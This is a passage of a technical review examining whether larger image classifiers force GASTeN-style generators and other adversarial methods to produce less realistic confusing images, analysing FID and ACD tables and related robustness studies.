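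A classifier can separate generated images from real ones almost completely even when the generated images look right. You and colleagues found that their classifiers struggled only when given just the lowest frequencies, which carry an image's broad shapes and shading. Finer detail was enough to identify a generated image. In *Sequential Training of GANs Against GAN Classifiers Reveals Correlated Knowledge Gaps*, Pathak and Dufour (2023) studied separate classifiers for GAN images, including those of a small DCGAN trained on MNIST, and argued that they work because GAN training leaves gaps that the discriminator misses. If clear generated digits carry these traces too, nearly everything a generator makes is slightly off the manifold. To show that confusing images are special, one would have to show that they are further off it than clear images from the same generator.

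### Judging images one at a time

A classifier trained to separate real from generated images gives each image its own score. But the score reflects whatever distinguishes that generator's output from real data, which may be a faint texture unrelated to the digit's shape. Friedman and Weiss had some success with a simpler method, which measures the distance from an image to its nearest neighbour in the training set. With a distance designed to match human perception, this method always beat chance at detecting images that did not belong. However, a rare but genuine digit may also be far from every training example.

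Kynkäänniemi and colleagues list precision and recall, two separate scores, among the alternatives to FID. Precision is the share of generated images that fall close to real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall close to generated ones. In the one-feature example, the generator that produced only genuine images from the middle would have high precision and low recall.

People can judge directly whether an image shows a plausible digit, and their judgement can differ sharply from what FID suggests. *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (2020) describes an MNIST generator with an FID of 8.80. It took about 300,000 of its images to find 1,000 that fooled an accurate classifier. Someone inspected those 1,000 and found only 663 valid. The other 337 had the wrong label or were too confusing even for a person. They were a third of the failures but only about 0.1% of all the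 generated images, too few to have much effect on an FID for the whole output.

Teixeira and colleagues also inspected their images by eye. They judged that those with an output of 0.5 were both realistic and ambiguous, and that the original and restored layers gave images of very similar quality. Their examples came from the largest classifier of 5s and 3s, for which the restored layers had about twice the FID of the original ones. The inspection was informal and had no independent raters, but it suggests that a twofold difference in FID between sets of generated digits can be hard to see.

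## What happened when larger classifiers were tested?

For the GASTeNv2 experiments, Teixeira and colleagues trained classifiers of three sizes on each of two pairs of digits, each for one epoch. The classifiers had one, two or four filters in the first block. Accuracy rose with size on both pairs, from 97.55% to 98.15% to 99.12% for 7s and 1s, and from 91.85% to 94.37% to 96.32% for the harder 5s and 3s.

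Even the four-filter network is weak for this task. In his thesis, de Jong trained a more ordinary convolutional network, with a layer of 128 units after its convolutions, on the same 5s and 3s. It classified about 99% of the digits correctly after one epoch. The "larger" classifiers are only larger than the one-filter network, and all three are smaller than what people would normally use.

Teixeira and colleagues trained 24 generators against each classifier. Six had GASTeN's original layers and the confusion-distance loss, one for each combination of three values of α and two lengths of pre-training. Six more had the restored layers and the same settings. The remaining twelve had the restored layers and the Gaussian loss, with three values of α, two variances and the same two lengths of pre-training. They selected the generator with the lowest ACD from each group.

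The paper gives scores by classifier size only for 5s and 3s. For 7s and 1s, it plots the scores for all three sizes together, which hides any trend with size.

| Generator | Filters in first block | α | Pre-training epochs | FID | ACD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original layers, confusion distance | 1 | 20 | 5 | 7.44 | 0.221 |
| | 2 | 30 | 10 | 9.54 | 0.290 |
| | 4 | 30 | 10 | 13.46 | 0.331 |
| Restored layers, confusion distance | 1 | 30 | 10 | 22.37 | 0.083 |
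| | 2 | 25 | 10 | 23.42 | 0.116 |
| | 4 | 30 | 10 | 26.69 | 0.127 |
| Restored layers, Gaussian loss (σ² = 0.005) | 1 | 1 | 5 | 28.42 | 0.081 |
| | 2 | 1 | 10 | 29.95 | 0.103 |
| | 4 | 1 | 5 | 34.63 | 0.110 |

FID rises each time the classifier gets larger, in all three groups. From one filter to four, it rises by 6.0 points with the original layers, 4.3 with the restored layers and 6.2 with the Gaussian loss. Most of the increase comes between two filters and four. Three sizes are too few to tell whether FID would keep rising for larger networks or level off.

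ACD rises at every step as well. The images made against larger classifiers were therefore less realistic by FID, and they also confused their target classifier less. Teixeira and colleagues use these numbers to compare layers and losses and don't comment on the trend with size.

### Unequal settings and unequal confusion

The rows of the table differ in more than the classifier. With the original layers, α was 20 for the generator trained against the one-filter classifier and 30 for the other two generators. A larger α reduces realism, so it could explain the first increase in FID, from 7.44 to 9.54.

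Differences in settings can't account for the whole pattern, because each group contains two rows with identical settings. With the original layers, these are the rows for two and four filters, and FID rises from 9.54 to 13.46. In the other two groups, they are the rows for one and four filters, and FID rises from 22.37 to 26.69 and from 28.42 to 34.63. These three comparisons are the paper's best evidence that the classifier itself affects FID.

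Another objection is that the images were not equally confusing. Settings that make images more confusing (lower ACD) usually make them less realistic (higher FID). In one search on 8s and 0s, de Jong found a generator with an FID of 11.99 and an ACD of 0.43, and another with an FID of 29.73 and an ACD of 0.29. He also saw that the generator had added noise to images with an ACD of about 0.25. If the larger classifiers' generators produced images with higher FIDs and lower ACDs, they might simply have traded more realism for confusion.

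Scores on both measures were worse against the larger classifiers. For the restored layers with the confusion distance, the lowest ACD among the six settings against the four-filter classifier was 0.127, with an FID of 26.69. Against the one-filter classifier, at least one setting had a lower ACD and an FID of 22.37. If an ACD of 0.127 or less was required, the smaller classifier therefore allowed more realistic images. The same is true of the other two groups. Matching the smaller classifier's ACD would probably have made the images against the larger one even less realistic, so the table may understate the difference.

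One complication is that each classifier's ACD depends on its own outputs. Two classifiers can have the same boundary and still give different outputs on either side of it. An image slightly on the 5 side might get 0.6 from one and 0.8 from the other, so its ACD would be higher under the second.

The smaller classifier seems to have been less sure of ordinary digits. Teixeira and colleagues report a loss of 0.292 for the one-filter classifier of 5s and 3s and 0.116 for the four-filter one. If this is cross-entropy, the usual loss for such networks, the one-filter classifier typically gave the correct digit a probability of about 0.75 ($e^{-0.292}$) and the four-filter one about 0.89. Some of the difference in ACD therefore probably existed before the generator made any confusing images. The ACD of real digits, or of images from a GAN never trained against the classifier, would show how much,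 but Teixeira and colleagues report neither.

The effect of accuracy is harder to separate from that of size. As the number of filters increases from one to four, the error rate falls from 8.2% to 3.7% and FID rises. These results are equally consistent with capacity raising FID and with accuracy raising it, whatever the size of the network. Training the smallest network for longer, or stopping a larger one early, could produce two classifiers of different sizes but similar accuracy. The experiment has no such pair because every network was trained for one epoch.

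### Were the generators trained more than once?

Teixeira and colleagues remeasured the nine selected settings with 10,000 images and reported the mean and standard deviation over three runs. They also counted the images near the boundary, with outputs between 0.4 and 0.6, and scored those separately.

| Generator | Filters | FID, all images | FID, near boundary | Images near boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
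| Original layers, confusion distance | 1 | 5.84 ± 0.11 | 9.21 ± 0.08 | 2,620 ± 30 |
| | 2 | 7.82 ± 0.10 | – | 2,021 ± 47 |
| | 4 | 11.82 ± 0.04 | – | 1,579 ± 37 |
| Restored layers, confusion distance | 1 | 20.54 ± 0.04 | 20.10 ± 0.08 | 6,756 ± 3 |
| | 2 | 20.68 ± 0.28 | 20.37 ± 0.61 | 4,777 ± 21 |
| | 4 | 24.72 ± 0.11 | 24.09 ± 0.12 | 4,595 ± 24 |
| Restored layers, Gaussian loss | 1 | 26.61 ± 0.09 | 26.14 ± 0.10 | 6,613 ± 62 |
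| | 2 | 28.64 ± 0.03 | 28.56 ± 0.18 | 5,482 ± 25 |
| | 4 | 32.77 ± 0.23 | 32.18 ± 0.36 | 5,074 ± 14 |

FID scores are still ordered by size, but with the restored layers and the confusion distance, the scores for one and two filters are nearly the same, at 20.54 and 20.68. The difference is smaller than the standard deviation of the two-filter score. The two-filter generator also had a lower α, 25 instead of 30, which may have hidden an effect of size. The scores for one and four filters, which have the same α, still differ by 4.2 points.

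The standard deviations are tiny compared with that gap, but how strongly they support the relation depends on what a "run" was, which Teixeira and colleagues don't explain. The standard deviations include chance variation in training only if they retrained the generator for each run, rather than drawing new images from the same one.

The image counts give a good clue. Suppose the generator is fixed and a share $p$ of its images falls near the boundary. The number of such images among 10,000 then varies by chance, with a standard deviation of

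$$\sqrt{10{,}000 \, p(1-p)}$$

This can't exceed 50. For the three classifiers with the original layers, it is 44, 40 and 36, and the reported values are 30, 47 and 37. The reported values range from 3 to 62 across all nine rows. Drawing new images is enough to explain variation of that size. Retraining would have had to reproduce the share of confusing images to within about half a percentage point nearly every time.

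No standard deviation for the overall FID in the table above is larger than 0.28, and GAN results rarely vary so little. In the later AmbiGANs experiments, where Teixeira and colleagues did train new models in each of three runs, the FID for handwritten 8s and 9s was 18.83 with a standard deviation of 4.23.

The first set of scores also suggests that the generators were reused. All nine FIDs fell between the first measurement and the second, by 1.3 to 2.7 points. Retraining would presumably have raised some scores and lowered others. If the generators stayed the same and the first measurement used fewer images, every score should fall, because FID is biased upwards in small samples. So the three runs almost certainly reused one trained generator per row.

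That leaves only one generator for each combination of classifier, layers and loss. If retraining changed FID as much here as it did for AmbiGANs, the difference between two generators would have a standard deviation of about 6 points ($\sqrt{2} \times 4.23$). The FID gaps between one filter and four are no larger than that, so no single gap is convincing by itself.

The agreement between the three groups is better evidence. Three scores fall into ascending order by chance one time in six, and three independent sets all do so one time in 216. However, the groups are not fully independent, because they share three classifiers. If the four-filter network happened to finish its one epoch of training with an unusually awkward decision boundary, that would have raised the FID in every group.

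The results are fairly good evidence that these particular classifiers differ in how realistic their confusing images are. They are much weaker evidence that size causes the difference, since there is only one classifier of each size. Training several classifiers per size from different random starting weights would have taken little compute with networks this small.

### Images near the boundary

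The overall FID covers every image from a generator, including clear 5s and 3s that the classifier recognises confidently. The FID of images near the boundary is therefore more relevant to a claim about confusing images. With the restored layers, it also rises with classifier size, from 20.10 to 24.09 under the confusion distance and from 26.14 to 32.18 under the Gaussian loss. The larger classifiers had fewer images near the boundary, which inflates their scores somewhat, but the overall scores use equal numbers of images and rise by about the same amount.

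Oddly, the images near the boundary score no worse than the generator's output as a whole. In all six rows with the restored layers, their FID is slightly better, by 0.1 to 0.6 points, even though it is computed from fewer images. If the only cause of the lower realism were that the larger classifier's boundary passed through less realistic images, we would expect the images near it to score worse than the rest. It seems more likely that training against the larger classifier lowered the realism of everything the generator made.

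This comparison is cruder than it looks, though, because between 46% and 68% of the images in these rows were near the boundary, and those images also count toward the overall score. A separate FID for the images the classifier was confident about would have been more informative.

The original layers would have given a cleaner test, because only 16% to 26% of their images were near the boundary. But the two larger classifiers had fewer near-boundary images than the 2,048 needed for a score. The two-filter classifier fell short by 27 images on average. Generating about 10,200 images instead of 10,000 would have been enough for the two-filter classifier, and about 13,000 would have been enough for the four-filter one. Without these scores, the results don't show whether near-boundary realism falls as classifiers get larger under the original layers.

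### Other choices move FID more

Quadrupling the number of filters in the classifier changed FID by 4 to 6 points. Restoring the generator's convolutional layers changed it by 15 points for the smallest classifier, and switching from the confusion distance to the Gaussian loss added another 6 points. A generator with the original layers had a better FID against the largest classifier (13.46) than one with the restored layers had against the smallest (22.37). However, the images from the generator with the original layers were much less confusing.

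The original layers have the lowest FID scores, although the abstract describes them as the "highest". The results section calls them the "best", which must be what "highest" means in the abstract.

The AmbiGANs results are another reason not to treat FID as a property of the classifier. The target was the average of 50 classifiers, which almost certainly had more parameters in total than a single four-filter network. For 8s and 9s, the ACD was 0.08, about the same as for the one-filter classifier of 5s and 3s with the restored layers, but the FID was lower, at 18.83 compared with 22.37. The images for the higher-capacity target were therefore about as confusing and, if anything, more realistic.

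This isn't a fair test of the relation either. The digits were different, the GAN trained for 100 epochs before the classifiers were added, and Teixeira and colleagues selected results for low FID instead of low ACD as before. The test does suggest that longer training and a different way of choosing results can outweigh any effect of a few extra filters.

### A correlation across five pairs of classes

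Gomes and colleagues observed "some correlation between the model complexity and GASTeN FID scores" in a 2024 workshop paper. The abstract of the 2023 paper *GASTeN* describes realistic images that are closer to the decision boundary, but doesn't mention classifier size.

Gomes and colleagues tested three sizes of classifier on each of five pairs: 7s and 1s, 8s and 0s, 5s and 3s, dresses and tops, and sneakers and sandals. They kept α at 25 throughout, which avoids one of the problems with the GASTeNv2 table. Across the 15 cases, the correlation between the number of filters and FID was 0.52. If the cases were independent, a correlation that strong would arise by chance slightly less than one time in 20.

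The digit classifiers had one, two or four filters, and the clothing classifiers had four, eight or sixteen. Anything that makes generated clothing score worse than generated digits will therefore look like an effect of classifier size.

This could easily produce the whole correlation. If size had no effect, and all nine digit cases had one FID and all six clothing cases a higher one, the correlation between filters and FID would still be 0.72, above the 0.52 that Gomes and colleagues found. Clothing does seem to score worse in this line of work. In the AmbiGANs experiments, the FID was 37.37 for dresses and T-shirts and 18.83 for digits. The clothing generators also trained for longer, both before and after the classifier was added.

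Gomes and colleagues report only a combined correlation, which could occur whether the effect within each pair is strong or absent. Their result therefore adds little to the three rising columns of FIDs in GASTeNv2. Calculating the correlation separately for each dataset, or for each pair, would avoid this problem.

They had expected the correlation, reasoning that more images are difficult for a classifier with less capacity, so it gives more uncertain outputs. They also mention a contrary case, the one-filter classifier of 5s and 3s, whose images were realistic overall but not near the boundary. Only its score near the boundary goes against the correlation, because its low overall FID is what the correlation predicts for a small classifier.

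De Jong's thesis also covers five pairs, four of digits and one of clothing, and tests classifiers with up to eight filters. But his automatic search chose the number of filters, along with α and the learning rates, and he doesn't break down the scores by classifier size. The search could also improve both FID and ACD by choosing a classifier that is easier to confuse. If the pattern in GASTeNv2 holds for 8s and 0s, a smaller classifier would be easier to confuse, so choosing one may account for some of his improvement on the original method's scores for that pair.

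## Does the relation hold for other architectures, datasets and attacks?

The direct evidence comes from tiny classifiers of digits and clothing, one small GAN and one kind of fooling. Studies of larger networks cover many more architectures, datasets and attacks, but each measures only part of the relation. Some vary classifier size and count mistakes without scoring the realism of the images. Others score realism but compare classifiers that differ in much more than size.

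A success rate can still be relevant to realism. An attack that may change an image only up to a fixed amount will fail more often against a classifier that is harder to fool. An attack without that limit might succeed every time, but its images would be less realistic when the classifier is harder to fool. So if fooling larger classifiers does require less realistic images, attacks with a fixed limit should succeed less often against them. The success rate could also fall because larger classifiers tend to be more accurate on images of every kind.

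### Altered photographs

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 ImageNet classifiers with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters. Even the smallest is thousands of times larger than the networks Teixeira and colleagues used. Zimmerli and colleagues randomly shifted the colours, brightness or contrast of photographs, laid semi-transparent patterns over them and pasted in other objects. They also used existing collections of corrupted photographs and of artistic renditions of ImageNet's classes. They counted a classifier as fooled if it labelled the original image correctly but mislabelled the altered one.

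The attack success rate, averaged over all these alterations and given in percent, fell with the number of parameters $N$:

$$\text{ASR} = 141.18 - 13.39 \log_{10} N$$

On the fitted line, a classifier with ten times as many parameters is fooled about 13 percentage points less often. The line gives fooling rates of 42% for ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 25.6 million parameters, and 20% for DINOv2-G, which has 1.14 billion. It can't hold far outside the tested range, because it reaches 0% at about 35 billion parameters and 100% at about 1,200.

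Larger models were usually also trained on more images, so the trend could partly reflect the amount of training data. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both variables together, the drop was still 12.5 points for a tenfold increase in parameters, but only 0.5 points for a tenfold increase in training images. The DINOv2 family is a cleaner comparison because its four models, which range from 23 million to 1.14 billion parameters, were all trained on the same 142 million images. The larger ones were harder to fool.

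Size leaves a lot unexplained, though. For Swinv2-L, which has 198 million parameters, the line predicts a success rate of 30%, but the measured rate was 16.8%. That gap is as big as the effect of a tenfold increase in size. The rate for DINOv2-G, 10.3%, was also much lower than predicted.

The larger problem is that none of these attacks searches for the change that a particular classifier handles worst. A classifier can do well on images with random colour shifts and circles and still fail on a faint pattern computed from its own gradients. Zimmerli and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing gradient-based attacks next.

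They also didn't measure realism, though a realism score would not have varied much between classifiers in this experiment, since all of them faced the same kinds of alteration. They did check that people could still recognise the images under one of the harshest masks. Six people sorted masked photographs into ten easy classes with an accuracy above 93% at every opacity, while even the best of the five models in that comparison got about 13% wrong at the highest opacity. People can easily recognise a photograph with a pattern laid over it, but it is hardly realistic. The results therefore show that larger classifiers resist certain unrealistic images better, but they don't show that the images that fool larger classifiers are less realistic.

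### Searching for the worst small change

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) did use a worst-case search. Its attacks could change each pixel of a CIFAR-10 image by at most 8/255 of its range, and followed the classifier's gradient for up to 40 steps to find the most damaging change. All the classifiers had been through adversarial training, which attacks the training images at every step and teaches the network to label the attacked versions correctly. They were all WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters.

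They fitted the loss of these networks with a formula that has the following shape:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are quantities estimated from the results. Adding parameters shrinks only the first term, so the loss can't fall below the sum of the other two, and robustness levels off. Bartoldson and colleagues let $B$ and $E$ depend on the quality of the training images, most of which came from generative models. They measured that quality by FID, which here describes the training images rather than the images that fooled the classifier.

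Even with unlimited parameters and unlimited perfect data, the formula predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%. People also scored about 90% in a small test. They missed the rest because the attack had changed those images so much that the original labels no longer fitted, so a classifier that gives a different label may well be right. One photograph of a horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse to them.

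The best network in 2024 was well below that ceiling, with 74% accuracy under a standard set of attacks, 3 points above the previous record. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that matching people by scale alone would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. Below that ceiling, accuracy also depended on more than the number of parameters. By balancing network size and training data better, they beat the earlier record by a point with the same amount of computation and a network a third of the size.

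This result is stronger evidence than the altered photographs that capacity makes a classifier harder to fool, because the attack adapts to each network and the networks share a design. But the limit of 8/255 also caps the loss of realism, so the experiment can't show how unrealistic the images would have to become if the attack had no such limit.

The invalid images suggest that a classifier that is harder to fool might push attacks towards mislabelled images rather than ugly ones. Bartoldson and colleagues cite work by Gaziv and co-authors, who found that people are more easily fooled by images made to attack a network if that network was trained to be robust. An attack on such a network may have to change what the picture appears to show, and the result could be a natural picture of something else or one that people also find ambiguous.

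### Generated photographs of a true and a false class

Realism is easier to judge when an attack has no limit on how much it can change the image. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) used Stable Diffusion 1.5, a publicly available diffusion model, to make photographs from scratch that a classifier would mislabel. It targeted ResNet-50, Inception-v3 (the network used to compute FID) and ViT-H, the largest model tested. ViT-H is a transformer, which splits an image into patches and learns how the patches relate to one another.

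Their method builds on the observation that many real photographs fool classifiers because they contain features associated with the wrong class. A classifier that has learned to connect sharks with open water may mislabel a shark lying on sand. NatADiff therefore mixes something of the wrong class into the picture. At each of 200 steps, the diffusion model estimates the noise to remove, and NatADiff adjusts the estimate:

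$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon + (1-\mu)\,\omega\, v_{\text{true}} + \mu\rho\, v_{\text{both}} - s\beta g$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the estimate without any prompt, $v_{\text{true}}$ is how the estimate changes when the prompt names the true class, and $v_{\text{both}}$ is how it changes when the prompt names both classes. The direction $g$ raises the classifier's probability for the wrong class. The mixing weight $\mu$ starts at 0.2. The parameters $\omega$, $\rho$ and $s$ set the strength of each influence, and $\beta$ depends on how noisy the image still is.

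The method computes $g$ by averaging the classifier's outputs over several transformed copies of the image. Rotating or cropping an image often destroys a faint adversarial pattern, so the averaging favours visible features.

Collins and colleagues also tested an earlier method, classifier guidance, which leaves out the "both classes" term. For each method, they chose the wrong class either at random or by picking the one whose name was closest in meaning to the true class. The table gives the success rate against the target classifier, followed by the FID relative to ImageNet's validation photographs.

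| Method and wrong class | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | ViT-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| NatADiff, similar class | 99.3%, FID 51.4 | 99.4%, FID 50.5 | 99.6%, FID 53.9 |
| NatADiff, random class | 96.9%, FID 66.5 | 97.9%, FID 66.6 | 98.5%, FID 88.0 |
| Classifier guidance, similar class | 99.9%, FID 50.2 | 99.9%, FID 49.4 | 98.7%, FID 48.5 |
| Classifier guidance, random class | 99.6%, FID 48.9 | 99.6%, FID 51.0 | 92.6%, FID 48.5 |

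With NatADiff and a random wrong class, the pattern resembles that in the GASTeN experiments. The success rate is nearly the same for all three classifiers, but the FID is more than 20 points higher for the largest, ViT-H. Collins and colleagues attribute this to the strong boundary ViT-H has learned. They think the diffusion model had difficulty finding a workable image and introduced visible artefacts, which also inflated the success rate.

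When the wrong class was a similar one, the gap shrank to about 3 points. For ResNet-50 alone, going from a similar class to a random one added 15 points. It makes sense that partly turning a picture into something unrelated would make it less realistic than partly turning it into something similar.

Classifier guidance doesn't fit the pattern. Its images had the lowest FID against ViT-H, the largest classifier, however the wrong class was chosen. It fooled ViT-H slightly less often than the smaller networks, but still succeeded 98.7% of the time when the wrong class was a similar one. Collins and colleagues note that its images are almost the same as those the diffusion model would make without the attack, so the difference is a small perturbation. ViT-H can evidently be fooled by images as realistic, by FID, as those that fool the smaller networks. Whether an attack finds such images depends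 on whether it can use faint patterns, which NatADiff deliberately suppresses.

Even the 20-point gap has explanations besides size. ViT-H also differs from the other two classifiers in architecture and accuracy. Collins and colleagues chose the strength $s$ separately for each classifier, and if an image does not get the wrong label, the program increases both $s$ and $\mu$ and tries again. A classifier that is harder to fool can therefore end up with stronger settings, which act much like a higher $\alpha$ in GASTeN.

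The FIDs are rough because each set had only 2,000 images, fewer than the 2,048 features FID uses. A comparison set of real photographs scored 58.0, worse than nine of the twelve generated sets in the table. Differences of 2 or 3 points between classifiers probably mean very little, but sampling error seems unlikely to explain a difference of 20 points.

### Images that show nothing

The effect of classifier size can reverse if fooling a classifier means making it confident about a meaningless image. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated the evolutionary attacks of Nguyen and colleagues on AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, and on two later ones, ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16. They then tried a simpler attack, which needs no gradients. It starts from a black image, gives one randomly chosen pixel a random value in one colour channel, and keeps the change only if the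 classifier becomes more confident in a chosen class.

After 50,000 tries per class, the median confidence in the chosen class was 96.9% for AlexNet, 98.0% for ResNet-50 and 99.6% for ViT-B/16. ViT-B/16 reached a median of 95% after only 13,700 tries. The images are black with scattered coloured dots, and the program changed less than 4% of the pixels.

The difference was larger when the search evolved whole images of noise. With the same number of tries, ViT-B/16 reached 99.5% and ResNet-50 reached 79.5%. ViT-B/16 has more than three times as many parameters as ResNet-50, so here the larger network was much easier to fool. But in tests by Zimmerli and colleagues, ViT-B/16 was more robust than ResNet-50 to a faint mask over the photograph, so neither network was harder to fool in both cases.

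Gupta and colleagues compared only three classifiers, which also differed in design, so their results don't establish that extra parameters cause this overconfidence. The results also don't rule out the pattern in GASTeNv2, because a large classifier can give high confidence to scattered dots and low confidence to some well-formed digits. But they do undermine the assumption that an attack produces unrealistic images only after realistic ones have failed. A crude search very quickly found nonsense images that fooled ViT-B/16. A generator that has drifted away from realistic digits may have found an easier way to get the required output from the classifier.

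### The generator's own strength

A weak generator's FID could rise against harder classifiers because of its own limits, even if plenty of realistic images would fool them.

Pathak and Dufour ran an experiment that resembles GASTeN closely, except that their target was a detector of generated images. "Fooled" meant that the detector took a generated image for a real one. After training detectors on images from a pool of ordinary GANs, they trained new generators against both the usual discriminator $D$ and one of these detectors $C$, whose parameters stayed fixed. For the small DCGAN on handwritten digits, they used this loss:

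$$L_G = -\left[\frac{1}{1+\phi}\log D + \frac{\phi}{1+\phi}\log C\right]$$

$D$ and $C$ are the probabilities that each network assigns to the image being real, and $\phi$ sets the weight given to the detector. Finally, they tested the new generators on detectors that were not used to train them and had been trained on a different set of GANs.

With a large enough $\phi$, the DCGAN fooled the detector it had trained against, but it still did not fool the others. Its images also got worse as $\phi$ increased. At $\phi = 0.1$ it produced a variety of digits, but at $\phi = 1$, which weights the two networks equally, it produced almost nothing but the same slanted stroke. At the highest values its output no longer resembled digits.

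The much larger StyleGAN2, trained on faces, did not have this problem, and a $\phi$ of 0.001 was enough. ResNet-50 detectors caught 99.3% of the original generators' images but only 2.8% of the images from generators trained to fool one such detector. Pathak and Dufour repeated the cycle, each time training new detectors on the latest generators and then new generators against one detector from every earlier round. By the last round, each generator had to fool four ResNet-50 detectors with about 94 million parameters in total. The average FID was 36.98 at the start and 36.83 at the end, and the images looked no worse.

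If fooling more classifier capacity always made images less realistic, the FID should have risen over those rounds. It didn't, which makes the generator's strength a serious rival explanation for the rise in FID in GASTeNv2, where the generator was also based on DCGAN. But the two GANs worked on different images and faced different detectors, so the size of the generator is only one of several things that changed. An FID near 37 is also far worse than StyleGAN2 can achieve, and a generator closer to its best might have lost more realism. Finally, training a generator to pass its images off as real pushes it in the same direction as the discriminator does, whereas training it to get an output of 0.5 between two digits pushes it away from most of the training data.

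*Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* deals with confusing images proper. It presents a tool called Mimicry, which leaves the generator as it is and searches for inputs that produce such images. The generator is a StyleGAN, which first converts its random numbers into a stack of vectors. Vectors near the top of the stack control the overall shape and those near the bottom control colour. Mimicry generates an image of one class and checks which class the classifier considers second most likely. It then generates an image of that second class and blends the two stacks layer by layer:

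$$w' = \kappa w_0 + (1-\kappa) w_g$$

$w_0$ and $w_g$ are the stacks for the first and second images, and $\kappa$ holds one blending weight for each layer. An evolutionary search adjusts these weights until the classifier is undecided, using at most 15,000 predictions per image.

Every target classifier was a WideResNet-50-2, which has tens of millions of parameters. The study trained it separately on four datasets and used an existing version for ImageNet. The study also ran two other tools, Sinvad and DeepJanus, on the same classifiers. Sinvad uses a variational autoencoder, an older type of generator whose images are often blurry, and DeepJanus moves the control points of a line drawing. About 20 people per dataset looked at ten images from each tool and ticked every class they could recognise. The table shows how often they recognised at least one class.

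| Dataset | Mimicry | Sinvad | DeepJanus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 96.5% | 79.0% | 83.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 94.4% | 75.7% | 81.6% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 86.5% | 67.3% | 79.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 80.3% | 58.9% | – |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 71.1% | 70.7% | – |

Within a row, the classifier and dataset are the same, but the share of recognisable images varies by up to 21 percentage points. The classifier therefore can't be the cause of the difference. The generator may be only part of the cause, because the tools also search in different ways.

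The first row is also relevant to the digits in GASTeNv2. WideResNet-50-2 is much larger than a four-filter network, yet people recognised a digit in almost all of its confusing images. They saw the original digit 46.0% of the time and the second one 42.2% of the time, roughly as expected for images midway between two digits. High capacity evidently doesn't prevent a classifier from having recognisable confusing images. However, ten images are a small sample, and a badly drawn 5 can be recognisable without being realistic. The StyleGAN for digits had an FID of 0.91 on its ordinary output, but the study gives no FID for the confusing images alone.

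Recognisability falls by 25 points down the first column, although the classifier's design stays the same. More complicated pictures are harder to blend convincingly, and the generators also fit them less well. A similar effect could have inflated the correlation that Gomes and colleagues reported across datasets.

### Differences between classifiers of the same size

Classifiers with the same number of parameters can fail on different images. Pathak and Dufour found this most clearly with MobileNetV2, which had 2.3 million parameters in their version, compared with 23.5 million for ResNet-50 and 21.8 million for Inception-v3. For each design, they trained a StyleGAN2 generator to fool one detector, then tested the generator's images on ten others of the same design. The unseen detectors caught an average of 5% of the images for ResNet-50, 16% for Inception-v3 and 41% for MobileNetV2.

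The average for MobileNetV2 detectors obscures differences between them. In one set of ten, six formed a cluster in which a generator trained to fool any one detector mostly fooled the other five. Two others formed a second cluster, and every detector in the larger cluster caught at least 98% of the images from any generator trained to fool either of these two. Training a generator against several MobileNetV2 detectors at once made it better at fooling new ones.

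Pathak and Dufour suggest that capacity is the reason. A large detector learns most of the flaws that generated images share, so fooling it means removing nearly all of them. A small detector learns only some, and another small detector may learn others. That would fit the GASTeNv2 results quite well, since an image would have fewer requirements to meet to fool a smaller classifier. But capacity can't be the only reason. If MobileNetV2 learned only part of what ResNet-50 learns, a generator that fools ResNet-50 should fool MobileNetV2 too, yet the MobileNetV2 detectors still caught 31% of its images. Inception-v3 is about as large as ResNet-50, and its detectors caught 51% of them. The FIDs from the repeated rounds all come from ResNet-50 detectors, so they don't show whether a smaller detector would have allowed better images.

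Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, with no attack, in *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations*. They call an image "confusing" if a network classifies it using complicated combinations of image patches that don't generalize to new data. The network may be quite confident about such an image, so its output need not be close to an even split between classes.

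Zhang and colleagues compared ResNet-32 and ResNet-56, which have the same design but different depths. Networks that started from different random parameters had largely different sets of these images, even when their architecture and accuracy matched. The sets became similar when two networks shared the parameters of their first nine layers, even if one was a ResNet-32 and the other a ResNet-56. In another test, with networks trained on different photographs, sharing just the first layer was enough. They conclude that the early layers matter far more than depth or architecture. They base this on scatter plots, and didn't generate any images or measure realism.

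If something similar is true of images near the boundary, a classifier's random initial weights could matter as much as its number of filters. The first layer is a large part of a network with only two convolutional blocks. Two four-filter classifiers of 5s and 3s might then differ from each other as much as either differs from a one-filter classifier.

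## Why would a larger classifier need less realistic images?

If increasing a classifier's size does make the images that confuse it less realistic, there could be several reasons. A larger classifier makes fewer mistakes on real digits and tends to be more confident. It may also be harder for a small generator to learn from, or may represent the parts of a digit with less overlap. More than one of these explanations could be true, and some concern accuracy or training rather than size itself.

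### Fewer natural failures

The easiest way to fool a classifier that often mislabels real digits is to collect its mistakes. As mistakes get rarer, a set made up only of mistakes becomes less typical of the data. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence can measure how much less typical:

$$\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\ln \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right]$$

Here $p$ is the data distribution and $q$ is the distribution of generated images. The divergence is 0 when $p$ and $q$ are the same and grows as $q$ puts more images where $p$ has few. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

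Suppose every generated image has to fall in some region $R$, such as the set of images that the classifier mislabels. Let $p(R)$ be the share of real images in that region, and let $p_R$ be the data distribution restricted to it. Inside $R$, $p(x) = p(R)\,p_R(x)$, and substituting this into the definition gives

$$\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \text{KL}(q \,\|\, p_R) - \ln p(R) \;\geq\; -\ln p(R)$$

The divergence from $p_R$ is never negative and is zero when $q = p_R$. So the best possible generator draws images from $R$ in the same relative proportions as the data, and its output still differs from the data by $-\ln p(R)$.

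The error rates of the three classifiers of 5s and 3s, from the accuracies given earlier, can serve as $p(R)$:

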